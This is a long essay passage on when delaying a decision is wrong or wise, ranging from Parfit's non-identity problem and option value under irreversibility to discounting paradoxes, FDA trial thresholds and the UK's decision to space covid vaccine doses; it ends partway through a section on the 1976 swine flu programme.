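Some philosophers reply that the repugnant conclusion isn't repugnant, or that almost every credible theory leads to some version of it. These problems don't give us much reason to doubt Parfit's verdict about the girl, because adding and averaging both favour waiting if the number of children is the same. They give different answers about choices that change how many people there are, which includes most long delays.

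### Harming someone without making her worse off

Other philosophers think the daughter who dies in 2055 has a complaint of her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Seana Shiffrin, in which someone gives you a gold bar by dropping it on your head. You may gain more from the gold than you lose from the injury, but the injury still harms you. Elizabeth Harman similarly thinks that causing someone pain, disease, disability or death harms her even if she is no worse off overall. On this view, an act that gives someone both life and a painful illness harms her by causing the illness.

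One difficulty is that a surgeon who cuts open a patient's chest to save his life also puts him in a bad state. We need to explain why this is so different from cutting someone open for no reason, and the obvious explanation is that the patient is better off overall. *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* accepts that we can harm future people by polluting even if we don't make them worse off, but argues that this gives us a weaker reason not to pollute than we ordinarily think we have.

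Parfit also imagines a second 14-year-old girl, who has an illness that will make her sterile within a year. If she doesn't have a child now, she never will. Her child will have the same bad start and the same good life as the first girl's son, yet her choice seems beyond criticism, as long as it isn't worse for anyone else. If the first girl acted wrongly because of the bad state she put her son in, then the second girl acted just as wrongly. The difference seems to be that the first girl could have waited and had a child with a better start.

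It is also less clear that closing the laboratory harmed the daughter in Harman's sense. The gold bar causes the injury, but the disease would have killed people even if the government had never funded a laboratory. If closing it only allowed the disease to continue, the government may have failed to help the daughter rather than harmed her.

James Woodward thinks an act can wrong someone by violating her rights, even if it doesn't leave her worse off. If an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, it wrongs him, even if the plane later crashes and kills everyone on board. Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who agree to have a child and sell it into slavery for $50,000 makes this idea attractive. That particular child would probably not have existed without the contract, but it seems obvious that the parents have wronged their child.

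Parfit objects that people can waive their rights. The man who wrote to *The Times* was glad to be alive, and if we told him that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could reply that he waives that right. David Velleman answers that being glad you were born doesn't waive it. This seems plausible for the slave, who had no say in the contract between his parents and their customer.

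But rights can't explain everything that seems wrong with using up resources or delaying a cure. In one version of Parfit's resources case, later people are much better off than we are, though less well off than other people would have been if we had conserved more. It is hard to believe that these later people have a right to even better lives. Appealing to rights also seems to make too many acts wrong. If an enslaved couple with no hope of escape have a child, the child's right not to be a slave is no more secure than in Kavka's case, yet few people would say that the parents act wrongly.

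### Caring about whoever is born

Parents often care about their future child before they know who it will be. Hare thinks this can explain why the 14-year-old should wait. If she waits, "her first child" will refer to a different person, but her first child, whoever that is, will have a better start. Officials could likewise care about whoever turns 20 in the 2050s. If they close the laboratory, 10,000 of those people will die each year, while none will if they keep it open.

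Parfit had considered a similar suggestion and compared it to praising a general for always making his side the winning side, when he might do this by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, the girl can make things better for "her first child" by having a different child. This may be a good reason to wait, but it doesn't benefit any particular person, so we still need to know why it matters.

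*Existence* reports that Hare and Velleman disagree about people who might have existed but never will. Hare thinks they have interests and matter morally, while Velleman thinks we have no reason to care about them. If Hare is right, officials have a reason to care about the people who would have turned 20 if the laboratory had stayed open. But that claim is much more controversial than the claim that parents should care about their future child.

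The philosopher Melinda Roberts tries to show that many of these people do lose out. Before the laboratory closed, nobody could have predicted that the daughter would be born. Suppose her chance of existing was one in a billion whether the laboratory closed or stayed open. If she was born, she could expect to live 20 years with it closed and 80 with it open, so keeping it open gave her better prospects.

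Whether this helps depends on which facts we think matter. The daughter's prospects in 2030 may have been better with the laboratory open, but by 2055 we know that her parents met only because it closed. The argument is also weaker if the same child couldn't have had a better life, as with some genetic disorders. Roberts suggests that it is less clear in such cases that anyone acts wrongly.

### Could there be nothing wrong with it?

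David Boonin thinks we should accept that these choices aren't wrong, provided that they harm nobody else and the people they create have lives worth living. He suggests that we find this hard to believe because people with bad lives have usually been made worse off by something, and we judge the unusual cases as if they were ordinary. David Heyd goes further and thinks that it makes no sense to compare someone's life with never existing, and that we therefore can't harm even a miserable child by creating her.

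Both philosophers can still condemn the laboratory's closure, because it made 240,000 other people worse off. But if rebuilding the programme took 200 years instead of 30, another 1.7 million people would die, almost all of whom would owe their existence to the closure. On Boonin's view, their deaths would add almost nothing to the case against it. This is very hard to accept, even given Boonin's explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers who understand the non-identity problem still think it is wrong to use up the resources.

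Parfit worried that people who drew Boonin's conclusion might care less about the distant future. He admitted that if he had thought the identity of future people made a moral difference, he would have been tempted to suppress the argument for that reason.

### What extinction takes away

On a person-affecting view that covers only people alive now, the government in 2030 should count only the 200,000 deaths in the first row of the table. On a wider version, it should also count the 40,000 people who would have existed anyway. On an impersonal view, it should count all 300,000 deaths, and if that view adds up well-being, it should also count the good lives of children who were never born because their parents died at 20.

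The difference is far greater if a choice could lead to extinction. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life in total. He considered this an enormous disaster on a person-affecting view, but in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. The generations who would never be born don't count on this view. Even the wider version adds little, since most actions that affect the distant future also change who will live in it. Bostrom notes an exception for embryos and fetuses that already exist and may become people.

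If a government holds back a technology that would save lives but might cause extinction, the narrow view includes only the living people who would die during the wait or in a catastrophe. An impersonal view also includes everyone who would have lived afterwards. Two people who agree about all the risks could therefore disagree about whether to wait.

Miserable lives make the narrow view harder to defend. Most people believe it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer terribly and have nothing to live for. If her suffering is a reason not to create her, it seems that a happy child's happiness should be a reason to create him, and that the loss of countless happy lives should make extinction worse. Roberts replies that we can treat the two children differently because the miserable child suffers her loss in a world where she exists, while the happy child would miss out only in a world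 where he never exists. This reply is unlikely to satisfy someone who finds extinction especially terrible because of the future it would prevent.

### Effects nobody can foresee

A ten-minute delay can also change who is born. If a clinic runs late, a patient may get home later and conceive a different child, whose descendants will affect who is born for thousands of years. One of them might start or prevent a war. The philosopher James Lenman argued that almost every action has unforeseeable effects like these, and that they may be far more important than the effects we can predict. If the right action is the one with the best consequences overall, it seems we almost never know what we ought to do.

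Parfit thinks we can ignore effects on who is born when we can't predict what difference they will make. Greaves explains why this is often reasonable. We have no more reason to expect a war if the clinic runs late than if it runs on time, so the two possibilities cancel out when we estimate which option is better. The clinic should still run on time because patients dislike waiting.

But Greaves thinks some cases are harder, because we have evidence for both good and bad long-term effects. If the cure arrives in 2030 instead of 2060, for example, more people will probably live to have children. A larger population might produce more inventions, but also more pollution. We can't dismiss these effects as we dismiss the war, because we have specific reasons to expect each of them and no reason to think they will be equally large.

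## When is it better to wait and learn, and when must waiting stop?

If we can't tell whether an action will do more good than harm, we can sometimes wait until we know more. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considers a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road later, but they can't get the old forests back after felling the trees. Henry shows that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

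Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) reached a similar conclusion about developing wilderness. Both papers are about option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until we know more. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the term quasi-option value for the value of the information we gain by delaying an irreversible decision. This value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

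### A technology that may be unsafe

Suppose a new technology has a 70% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it yields 100 units of benefit in each of two periods. If it is unsafe, it does 400 units of irreversible harm whenever we release it. The options compare as follows:

- If we release it now, the expected value is 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 400 = 20.
- If we wait one period, learn the truth and release it only if it is safe, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 = 70.
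- If we wait one period and learn nothing, releasing it then would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50. We would do better to abandon it, which is worth 0.

Waiting is therefore 50 units better than releasing the technology now if we learn the truth, and 20 units worse if we don't. An official who postpones the release without arranging any research gains nothing from the delay.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. They compare an opportunity to invest with a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy something later at a fixed price. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see how the market develops first, so the factory has to earn enough to cover the value of that chance as well as its building costs. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental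 Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how their idea relates to the earlier one. In our example, Dixit and Pindyck would measure option value by comparing being able to wait and learn with having to decide now, which gives 50 units. Arrow and Fisher would compare waiting with learning to waiting without it, which gives 70.

Option value also raises how sure we need to be that the technology is safe before we release it. If we had to release it now or never, we should release it if its chance of being safe was above 67%. If we can find out whether it is safe by waiting, we should release it now only if that chance is above 80%. Between 67% and 80%, releasing it now would do more good than harm on average, but waiting would be better still.

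Waiting can be better than releasing the technology now even if the research might fail. Its value is 70 multiplied by the chance that the research reveals the truth, so waiting is better whenever that chance is above about 29%. Waiting can also be better when the research is not completely reliable. Suppose a test passes every safe technology but also passes a quarter of unsafe ones. Waiting for the result is then worth 70 − 0.3 × 0.25 × 400 = 40. We should release the technology without waiting only if the test would miss more than about 42% of unsafe ones.

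Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But sometimes we can learn only by acting, and then a small trial may be best. Suppose we release the technology to 1% of its users in the first period, which produces 1% of the benefit or harm and reveals whether it is safe. The trial is worth 0.7 × 101 − 0.3 × 4 = 69.5, almost as much as learning the truth without any release. However, some harms don't shrink with the size of the trial. An engineered organism that escapes from one field might spread as far as one that escapes from a hundred.

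Arrow and Fisher's reasoning is also less straightforward when people can choose how much land to develop. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann found that some conclusions about all-or-nothing development then need changing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists generally recognise. But it may not do so if people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later.

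### When waiting does irreversible harm

Waiting can remove options, since a dying patient can be treated only while she is alive. Suppose an epidemic will be over by the second period, and releasing the technology now would save lives worth 80 units if it is safe. If we wait, we lose those lives for good, so waiting and learning is now worth only 0.7 × (100 − 80) = 14 units, less than the 20 units from releasing it at once.

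Suppose instead that there is no epidemic, and that we can withdraw the technology after one period if it proves unsafe. If an unsafe technology would do only 40 units of harm in that time, releasing it now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 40 = 128.

| Situation | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| We learn the truth by waiting | 20 | 70 |
| We learn nothing by waiting | 20 | 0 |
| We learn the truth, but an epidemic kills people while we wait | 20 | 14 |
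| We learn the truth either way and can withdraw an unsafe technology | 128 | 70 |

Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to wait or a reason to act. The OECD notes that both the loss of benefits and the cost of a policy may be irreversible. If a country puts off cutting pollution, it may lose an ecosystem for ever. But if it spends heavily on equipment with only one use and the pollution turns out to be harmless, it can't get the money back. To decide which risk to take, we need to know not only whether each loss is permanent, but also how large and how likely it is, and whether we would learn enough in time to avoid it.

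### Does the precautionary principle help?

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments agreed on a version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Governments should therefore not wait for proof before protecting people. In our example, a 30% chance that the technology is unsafe is far from proof, but it is enough to justify holding the technology back for a period if we can learn whether it is safe. Because the measures have to be cost-effective, governments still need to consider what they would lose by taking them.

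A stronger version forbids anyone to release a product until they have shown that it is safe. This rule gives the right answer in our original example but the wrong one if the technology has a 99% chance of being safe. Releasing it immediately would then be worth 194, and waiting to find out whether it is safe would be worth 99. Waiting would avoid an expected harm of 4 but leave us 95 units worse off on average.

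The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids every option, because doing nothing also carries risks. In the epidemic, people may die whether or not we release the technology. A defender could reply that the principle applies only to harms we cause, not to those we fail to prevent. But this reply relies on the disputed distinction between doing and allowing harm, and someone who accepts that distinction could apply it to reversible harms as well.

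The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a limited version of the precautionary principle, under which we should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He would apply it only when we can't estimate the probabilities, some options could end in disaster, and we care relatively little about what we might gain by risking disaster. This seems reasonable when waiting is safe, but it doesn't help if waiting could end just as badly as acting.

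### Health programmes that look better every year

We can usually expect research to become less useful over time, so the case for waiting to learn tends to weaken, but other arguments for waiting never weaken. For example, Keeler and Cretin (1983) showed in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* that if we discount the costs of a health programme but not its benefits, delay always improves the programme unless our ability to produce those benefits declines too quickly.

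Brouwer, Niessen and colleagues (2005), in *Need for differential discounting of costs and health effects in cost effectiveness*, describe a programme that costs £30,000 and produces one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health. Suppose we discount costs at 5% a year and health at zero. If we postpone the programme for a year, its cost falls to £28,571 in today's terms, but the QALY still counts in full. Postponing it for ten years reduces the cost to £18,417, and for 100 years to £228. Waiting another year always makes the programme better value, so we never start it.

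Keeler and Cretin argued that we should therefore discount costs and benefits at the same rate. The programme then costs £30,000 per QALY whenever we start it. But this is a poor argument for pure time preference. The cost falls with delay when we don't discount the QALYs, because we can invest the money. If £30,000 earns 5%, we will have £31,500 next year, which is enough for 1.05 QALYs. The money would still buy more health later if we discounted the QALYs.

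Attema, Brouwer and Claxton (2018), in *Discounting in Economic Evaluations*, doubt that the paradox matters much in practice. Before 2004, British guidelines discounted costs at 6% and health at 1.5%, and Dutch guidelines have more recently used 4% and 1.5%. Neither country put off its health programmes for ever. Attema and colleagues accept that this doesn't refute the theory, and perhaps officials ignored what their discount rates implied.

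Health services usually have to decide whether to treat people who are ill this year, and treating them doesn't prevent a similar programme from helping other people next year. If both programmes are worth the money, the service should run both. The paradox arises when spending money now leaves less for later, but even then, a service that has to spend its budget within the year can't earn a return by saving it.

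Brouwer and colleagues also argue that people will pay more for a QALY as they get richer. If so, we should discount health at a lower rate than costs to reflect its growing value. John, Koerber and Schad (2019), in *Differential discounting in the economic evaluation of healthcare programs*, estimate that the value of health in Germany grows by 0.3% to 1.5% a year. They expect consumption to grow about 1.45 percentage points faster than health, and they get their range by multiplying this difference by a figure between 0.2 and 1 for how strongly willingness to pay for health responds to income. They also point out that the paradox assumes a constant money value for health.

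Allowing for this growth can prevent endless delay, though it may still favour a long one. Suppose a QALY is worth £40,000 now and its value grows by 2% a year, while the one-off programme costs £30,000 whenever it runs. Starting now gives a net benefit of £10,000. If we discount in money terms at 5%, the net benefit peaks at roughly £11,500 in today's terms if we start in about twelve years, and falls with further delay.

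The choice of discount rates can matter a great deal for prevention, where costs come early and benefits come late. Brouwer and colleagues cite a study in which a meningitis vaccine cost £15,710 per year of life gained when researchers discounted both costs and health at 6%, but £3,845 when they discounted health at 1.5% instead. *A systematic review of discounting in national health economic evaluation guidelines* found that 80.8% of 52 guidelines recommend equal rates and 9.6% recommend different ones. According to *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting*, the World Health Organization's WHO-CHOICE programme discounts costs at 3% and publishes results with health discounted at both 3% and zero.

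### A charity that never gives

Donors can face the same problem. Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, argues that if future lives matter as much as present ones, it may be better to let some people die now and save more people later. This seems to follow if people will continue to need cheap, life-saving help and either our money grows or the help gets cheaper. Suppose a donor has £1 million and can always save a life for £5,000. She can save 200 people today, or about 26,300 in a century if her money grows by 5% a year after inflation.

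Moller adds that a donor might benefit from the delay. She could buy a mansion that will rise in value, live in it for 30 years and leave the proceeds to charity. He doesn't think we can avoid the problem by rejecting consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts only by their results. Someone who believes only that we should save lives when doing so requires little sacrifice still needs a reason to choose a donation that saves fewer strangers over one that saves more.

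But if waiting is always better, the donor should never give. In 1995 Cliff Landesman discussed a similar problem about when a utilitarian should dissolve a charitable trust. If the trustees can always help more people by waiting another year, the trust never helps anybody.

Moller replies that in a few centuries people may no longer need this kind of help, and that the money is much less likely to reach them after a thousand years than after a few decades. Donors may also dislike risk, and some would rather save 100 people for certain than have a 50% chance of saving 201.

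These replies limit the delay only if the risks grow large enough. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone steals the fund or a war destroys it, the expected amount still grows by 2.9% a year. Waiting stops increasing the expected number of lives saved only when the yearly risk reaches about 4.8%. So Moller gives good reasons not to wait forever, but no way to decide between waiting ten years and waiting a hundred.

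Giving now can also have benefits that grow. A child who survives may later work, support a family and help her community escape poverty. A donor should give now if such benefits grow faster than her investments. Moller accepts that these benefits make delay worse, but he thinks we should give them less weight because they are uncertain. He also notes that they often won't apply to short-term disaster relief in a society that is otherwise doing well.

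He suspects most people resist his argument because present deaths seem more urgent and because it seems cruel to enjoy a mansion while people starve. He compares the donor to someone who leaves one man to drown to save two others down the road, which often seems permissible. But that rescuer goes straight to people already in danger, while the donor has to keep her promise for 30 years and hope her money will still be useful at the end. She therefore has more reason to doubt that she will save the larger number.

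### When every step seems reasonable

The philosopher John Pollock imagined a wine that gets better forever. If its owner is immortal, there is no best time to open it, because the wine would always be better later. If she waits for that reason every year, she never drinks it. The endless series of generations with their oil and minerals had the same problem.

If the owner might die before drinking the wine, there may be a best time to drink it. Suppose the wine is worth 10 units now and gains one unit a year, and the owner has a 2% chance of dying each year. When the wine is worth 20 units, waiting another year gives her a 98% chance of a wine worth 21, or 20.58 units on average, so she should wait. When it is worth 49, waiting another year gives her a 98% chance of a wine worth 50, which is also 49 on average. She should drink it then, because she gains nothing on average by waiting one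 more year, and waiting longer than that makes her worse off.

Warren Quinn described a different problem. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can turn the current up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he keeps accepting the money. After 1,000 increases he has $10 million but is in such agony that he would gladly give it all back to return to where he started.

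One response is that some of the increases must have been bad bargains. If being free of the pain is worth more than $10 million to him, the increases cost him more than $10,000 each on average, even though he couldn't feel them individually. But this assumes that we can divide his suffering into parts and add them up. Quinn thought the man's preference at each step could be reasonable even though he should not take every step. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman suggest that his goal of avoiding serious pain is vague. No single increase defeats it, so he can choose where to stop, as long as he stops before he has gone much too far.

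Many delays only look like this. Suppose a council keeps postponing a flood barrier by a week. Without it, the town has a 2% chance each year of a flood that would do £1 billion of damage. Each week's delay adds very little to the danger, but it costs the town about £385,000 in expected damage. After 20 years of postponements, the chance that the town has flooded at least once is about 33%. The council can see its mistake by comparing £385,000 with what it hopes to gain from another week's discussion, without needing a theory of vague goals.

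### Planning to act and then putting it off

People also delay because their preferences change as a date approaches. But someone who discounts the future at a constant rate will keep to her plan unless she learns something new. The patient who halves the weight she gives pain for each year it is delayed could have predicted every time she would postpone the dentist, and would have approved from the start.

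Under hyperbolic discounting, people discount steeply over short waits and more gently over long ones. One common formula divides a future benefit by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose D is in months and k is 1, an exaggerated figure. A woman with these preferences would choose £100 today over £120 next month, because the later sum counts as only £60. If we move both payments a year further away, the £100 counts as £7.69 and the £120 as £8.57, so she prefers the £120. A year later she will switch to the £100, even if she has learned nothing new.

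In a simpler model, which the economist David Laibson helped to popularise, people give everything after the present the same reduced weight. Suppose a man needs to sort out his accounts. The job will take six hours in January and two hours longer for each month he leaves it, and he gives work in later months half the weight of work this month. In January, the eight hours he would spend in February count as four, so he plans to do it then. In February, the ten hours he would spend in March count as five, so he puts it off again. If the deadline is in July, he keeps putting the job off by a month until July, when it takes him 18 hours.

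Knowing about the problem can help. Suppose a woman has the same job and the same impatience, but can predict her own behaviour. She still puts the job off in January. In February she realises that if she doesn't do it now, she will keep postponing it until July, when it will take 18 hours. She counts those hours as nine, which is more than the eight she would spend now, so she does the job immediately. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin have studied how much such foresight can change behaviour.

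Governments can behave like the man with the accounts if ministers care less about costs that will fall on their successors. Each government may sincerely want an old reservoir repaired soon but prefer that the next government pay for it. By contrast, a minister who postpones the work because engineers have found a serious fault in the design is responding to evidence, and may be following a consistent plan.

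### Choosing when to stop

A fixed deadline works well against this kind of procrastination, as long as the person can't extend it himself. If the man had to finish his accounts by the end of January, he would save 12 hours. American law similarly requires most private charitable foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. This prevents trustees from waiting for ever, even if they think they could always do more good later.

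A deadline can be harmful when we are waiting for information. If we had to release the possibly unsafe technology after one period and had learned nothing, we would lose 50 units on average. If we had to abandon it the day before conclusive results arrived, we would give up an option worth 70. It is safer to set a deadline for deciding and to say beforehand what we will do if the evidence is still unclear.

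We could instead use the evidence to decide when to stop. Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that investors should go ahead with an irreversible project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting. Suppose each year of waiting loses us 10 units of value, and a conclusive study would improve our decision by 60 units. If we consider only the next year, waiting is worthwhile as long as the study has more than a one in six chance of finishing that year.

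But considering only the next year can make us stop too soon. If the study can't finish for three years but will certainly finish in the fourth, waiting for it loses 40 units and gains 60. Someone who decided one year at a time would give up at the start, because the first year can't produce an answer. We should compare every length of wait that might be worthwhile.

People can also manipulate a rule based on evidence by asking for one more study whenever they dislike the results, or by stopping as soon as they like them. Suppose researchers test a drug that has no effect, checking their data five times with a test that has a 5% false positive rate. If they stop as soon as a result looks positive, their chance of wrongly concluding that the drug works is about 14%. Trials with several checks therefore need stricter standards, which researchers should set before they see any data. Open-ended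 delays, including a pause in AI development, similarly need end conditions that the people in charge can't keep changing.

More evidence won't help Quinn's self-torturer, who already knows what the device does. He could compare all the settings before he starts and choose a place to stop, perhaps at 200, with $2 million and a mild ache. This was roughly Quinn's own solution. At 200, he will still be tempted by another $10,000 for an increase he can't feel, and critics may ask why he should follow a plan he no longer prefers. He can answer that he expected this temptation when he made the plan. If it is a good enough reason to continue at 200, it will be just as good at 201 and at each later setting, and he will end up in severe pain. A donor can use the same reasoning to keep to the year she chose for giving her money away, unless she learns something new about the fund or the people it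 could help.

The immortal wine owner can't choose the best plan, because there isn't one. She can only decide how good the wine must be to satisfy her, and drink it when it gets there. She can't explain why she didn't wait one more year, but drinking the wine in any year is better than never drinking it. The mortal owner has less reason to settle for good enough. If she drinks her wine when it is worth 20 units, she gives up the plan of waiting until it is worth 49, which is worth about 27 on average after allowing for the chance that she dies first.

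## How large has the cost of waiting proved where it has been counted?

For a few real decisions, researchers have tried to estimate how waiting compared with acting, usually by modelling what would have happened if someone had decided differently. Their estimates depend on what people could have learned by waiting, what they could have learned only from early use, and whether a failure would have discouraged people from using the product later.

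### How much proof should a new drug need?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can mistakenly approve a new drug that doesn't work and has side effects, or reject one that works. In a trial of a given size, making one mistake rarer makes the other more common. Researchers usually design trials so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, then recruit enough patients to give a useful drug a good chance, often around 80%.

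In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what this 2.5% threshold should be to minimize harm to present and future patients. They put it between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly. On their assumptions, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

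An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the calculation. It scores the severity of a disease from 0 to 1 by adding the deaths it causes in a year to the years of healthy life that patients lose to disability, and dividing by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Rejecting a useful drug counts as a harm of this size to each patient, and approving a useless one counts as a harm of 0.07, a figure based on the harm that medical treatment does in the United States. The calculation also includes the harm a useless drug does to the patients who test it, and the delay that each extra patient in a trial of a useful drug causes for everyone else. The table shows the trial size and threshold that minimise the expected harm if half of all candidate drugs work.

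| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

Suppose 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer go through trials of the size in the table, and 50 of them work. With a threshold of 2.5%, the FDA would approve about 40 useful drugs and one useless one. With a threshold of 27.9%, it would approve 49 useful drugs and 14 useless ones. In the model, losing a useful drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one, so the nine extra useful drugs easily outweigh the 13 extra useless ones.

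But the model counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm of rejecting a useful drug, as if the drug would have cured it. Most new cancer drugs do much less. If a drug would remove only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the same formula gives a threshold of about 3.6%, which is close to the usual standard. The case for a much laxer threshold is therefore strongest for drugs that might help a great deal, and we can't identify those drugs from the severity of the disease alone.

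The best threshold also depends on how many candidate drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that if 60% of drugs for pancreatic cancer work instead of 50%, the best threshold rises to 51.2%, which would let through more than half of the ineffective ones. If only 30% work, it falls to about 11%. The FDA has since published draft guidance on using earlier evidence in this way. According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the guidance treats such starting probabilities as pre-study information, although people sometimes describe them as subjective beliefs.

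The model leaves out the effect of a laxer threshold on trust. About 22% of the approved drugs in our example would be useless under that threshold, compared with 3% under the usual one, so doctors would have less reason to rely on an approval. The model also treats approval as a single yes-or-no decision. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention proposals to approve drugs in stages, which would let regulators learn from early patients before allowing wider use.

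### Victims nobody can name

If a drug kills a patient, her family may find out and a newspaper may report it, but when a useful drug arrives two years late, nobody can usually say who died because of the delay. Suppose the drug would have saved one in ten of the patients who died waiting. Their relatives can't tell which ones, and many will never have heard of the drug. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), describes the patients who die because of such delays as buried in an "invisible graveyard". He argues that the FDA has an incentive to delay new drugs because it suffers more for approving a bad drug than for failing to approve a good one.

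The incentive is plausible, but there is little evidence that it changes decisions. The Mercatus Center, a policy institute, says that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious, but it supports this partly by citing Tabarrok and Montazerhodjat and Lo. Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation may show that the standard is too strict for some diseases, but it doesn't show why. Fear of blame also doesn't explain why the same standard is too lax for prostate cancer and diabetes. Montazerhodjat and Lo offer a more mundane explanation, that researchers borrowed the usual figures from other industries, particularly manufacturing, and apply them to every disease. The FDA has four programmes that speed up drug approval for serious conditions, but its published descriptions of them don't mention a laxer threshold.

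### Delaying one dose to bring forward another

In December 2020, Britain had two vaccines against covid-19 but not nearly enough of either. The plan was to give two doses three weeks apart. On 30 December, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which advises the government, recommended waiting up to 12 weeks before the second dose so that more people could get their first sooner. The UK Chief Medical Officers (2020) told doctors that for every 1,000 people who had a second dose in January, 1,000 others would go without a first.

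In Pfizer's trial, the vaccine prevented only 52.4% of cases between the first dose and the second. But most of these cases occurred soon after the injection, before the vaccine had time to work. JCVI's *Optimising the COVID-19 vaccination programme for maximum short-term impact* (2021) counted only cases from days 15 to 21 and estimated the efficacy at 89%. There were so few of these cases that the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 52% to 97%.

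JCVI's modelling annex, *Comparison between 1 and 2 dose prioritisation* (2021), starts from the rule that if everyone faces the same risk and protection lasts, first doses should have priority as long as one dose gives more than half the protection of two. The annex assumed that one Pfizer dose prevents 89% of cases and two prevent 95%, so a first dose would do about 15 times as much good as a second. If the first dose had prevented only 52%, the second would have added 43 percentage points, and first doses would still have been slightly better. The committee therefore didn't need a precise estimate to choose, but it did need protection to last for most of the 12 weeks.

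But people don't all face the same risk. The over-80s made up 5% of the population but 60% of covid deaths. BMJ's *Maximising the benefit of the UK covid-19 vaccination programme* (2021) used death rates in this age group to estimate that every 260 to 330 first doses would prevent one death. Once most very old people have had a first dose, giving them a second may do more good than giving a first to someone much younger. The annex estimated that this point would come after 13.6 million first doses if one dose gave 90% of the protection of two, and after 8.9 million if it gave 85%.

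Pfizer objected that its trial had tested only a three-week gap, as The London Economic reported. The British Medical Association called rescheduling second doses "grossly unfair" to at-risk patients who already had appointments, in a statement cited in Independent SAGE's *Comment on proposal to reschedule second dose* (2021). These patients had a real complaint, since they had planned around getting both doses on time. But keeping to their appointments would have left other vulnerable people with no protection during a deadly winter.

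Two later studies suggest that delaying second vaccine doses saved thousands of lives. Keeling, Moore and colleagues (2023) estimate in *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting* that the delay prevented 4,000 to 9,000 deaths and 32,000 to 72,000 hospital admissions in England by September 2021. O'Hare reports in *Delaying second doses of vaccine reduced COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths* that a team at Imperial College London put the figures at about 10,000 deaths and 58,000 admissions. Both teams fitted a model to the real epidemic and then ran it again with a three-week gap between doses.

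Both models assume that people would have behaved the same way whichever gap the government chose, which is unlikely. If hospitals had filled up faster, people would probably have been more careful and the government might have lifted restrictions later. The delay may therefore have saved fewer lives than the models estimate, and some of its benefit may have come as an earlier return to normal life.

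The government could have waited for a trial of the 12-week gap, but many people would have died before the results arrived. Instead it adopted the gap and learned about its effects along the way. Researchers later found that a 12-week gap produced about 2.4 times as many antibodies as a four-week gap for the AstraZeneca vaccine, and 1.4 times as many for Pfizer's. Keeling and colleagues get their higher estimates by taking this into account. In May 2021 the government shortened the gap to eight weeks because people worried that one dose gave too little protection against the new Delta variant. It could do this because postponing a dose, unlike cancelling it, left the option of giving it sooner.

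The same delay wouldn't have been right everywhere. *Importance of vaccine action and availability and epidemic severity* used three models of the Czech epidemic to compare gaps of 21 and 42 days between doses. The 42-day gap was better when the epidemic was severe, doses were scarce and the vaccine mainly prevented severe illness, while the 21-day gap was better when the epidemic was mild, supplies were good and the vaccine prevented infection. *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic* reviews an American study in which a longer gap would have prevented deaths, but might have led to more infections among people given the Pfizer vaccine if few people were already immune and protection from one dose faded.

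### A vaccine for an epidemic that never came

The United States had acted quickly against another expected pandemic in 1976, with much worse results. That February, laboratories found a new swine flu virus among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed it had spread to more than 200 recruits. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain why officials felt they had to decide at once. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished that year's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they couldn't make more vaccine for several months.

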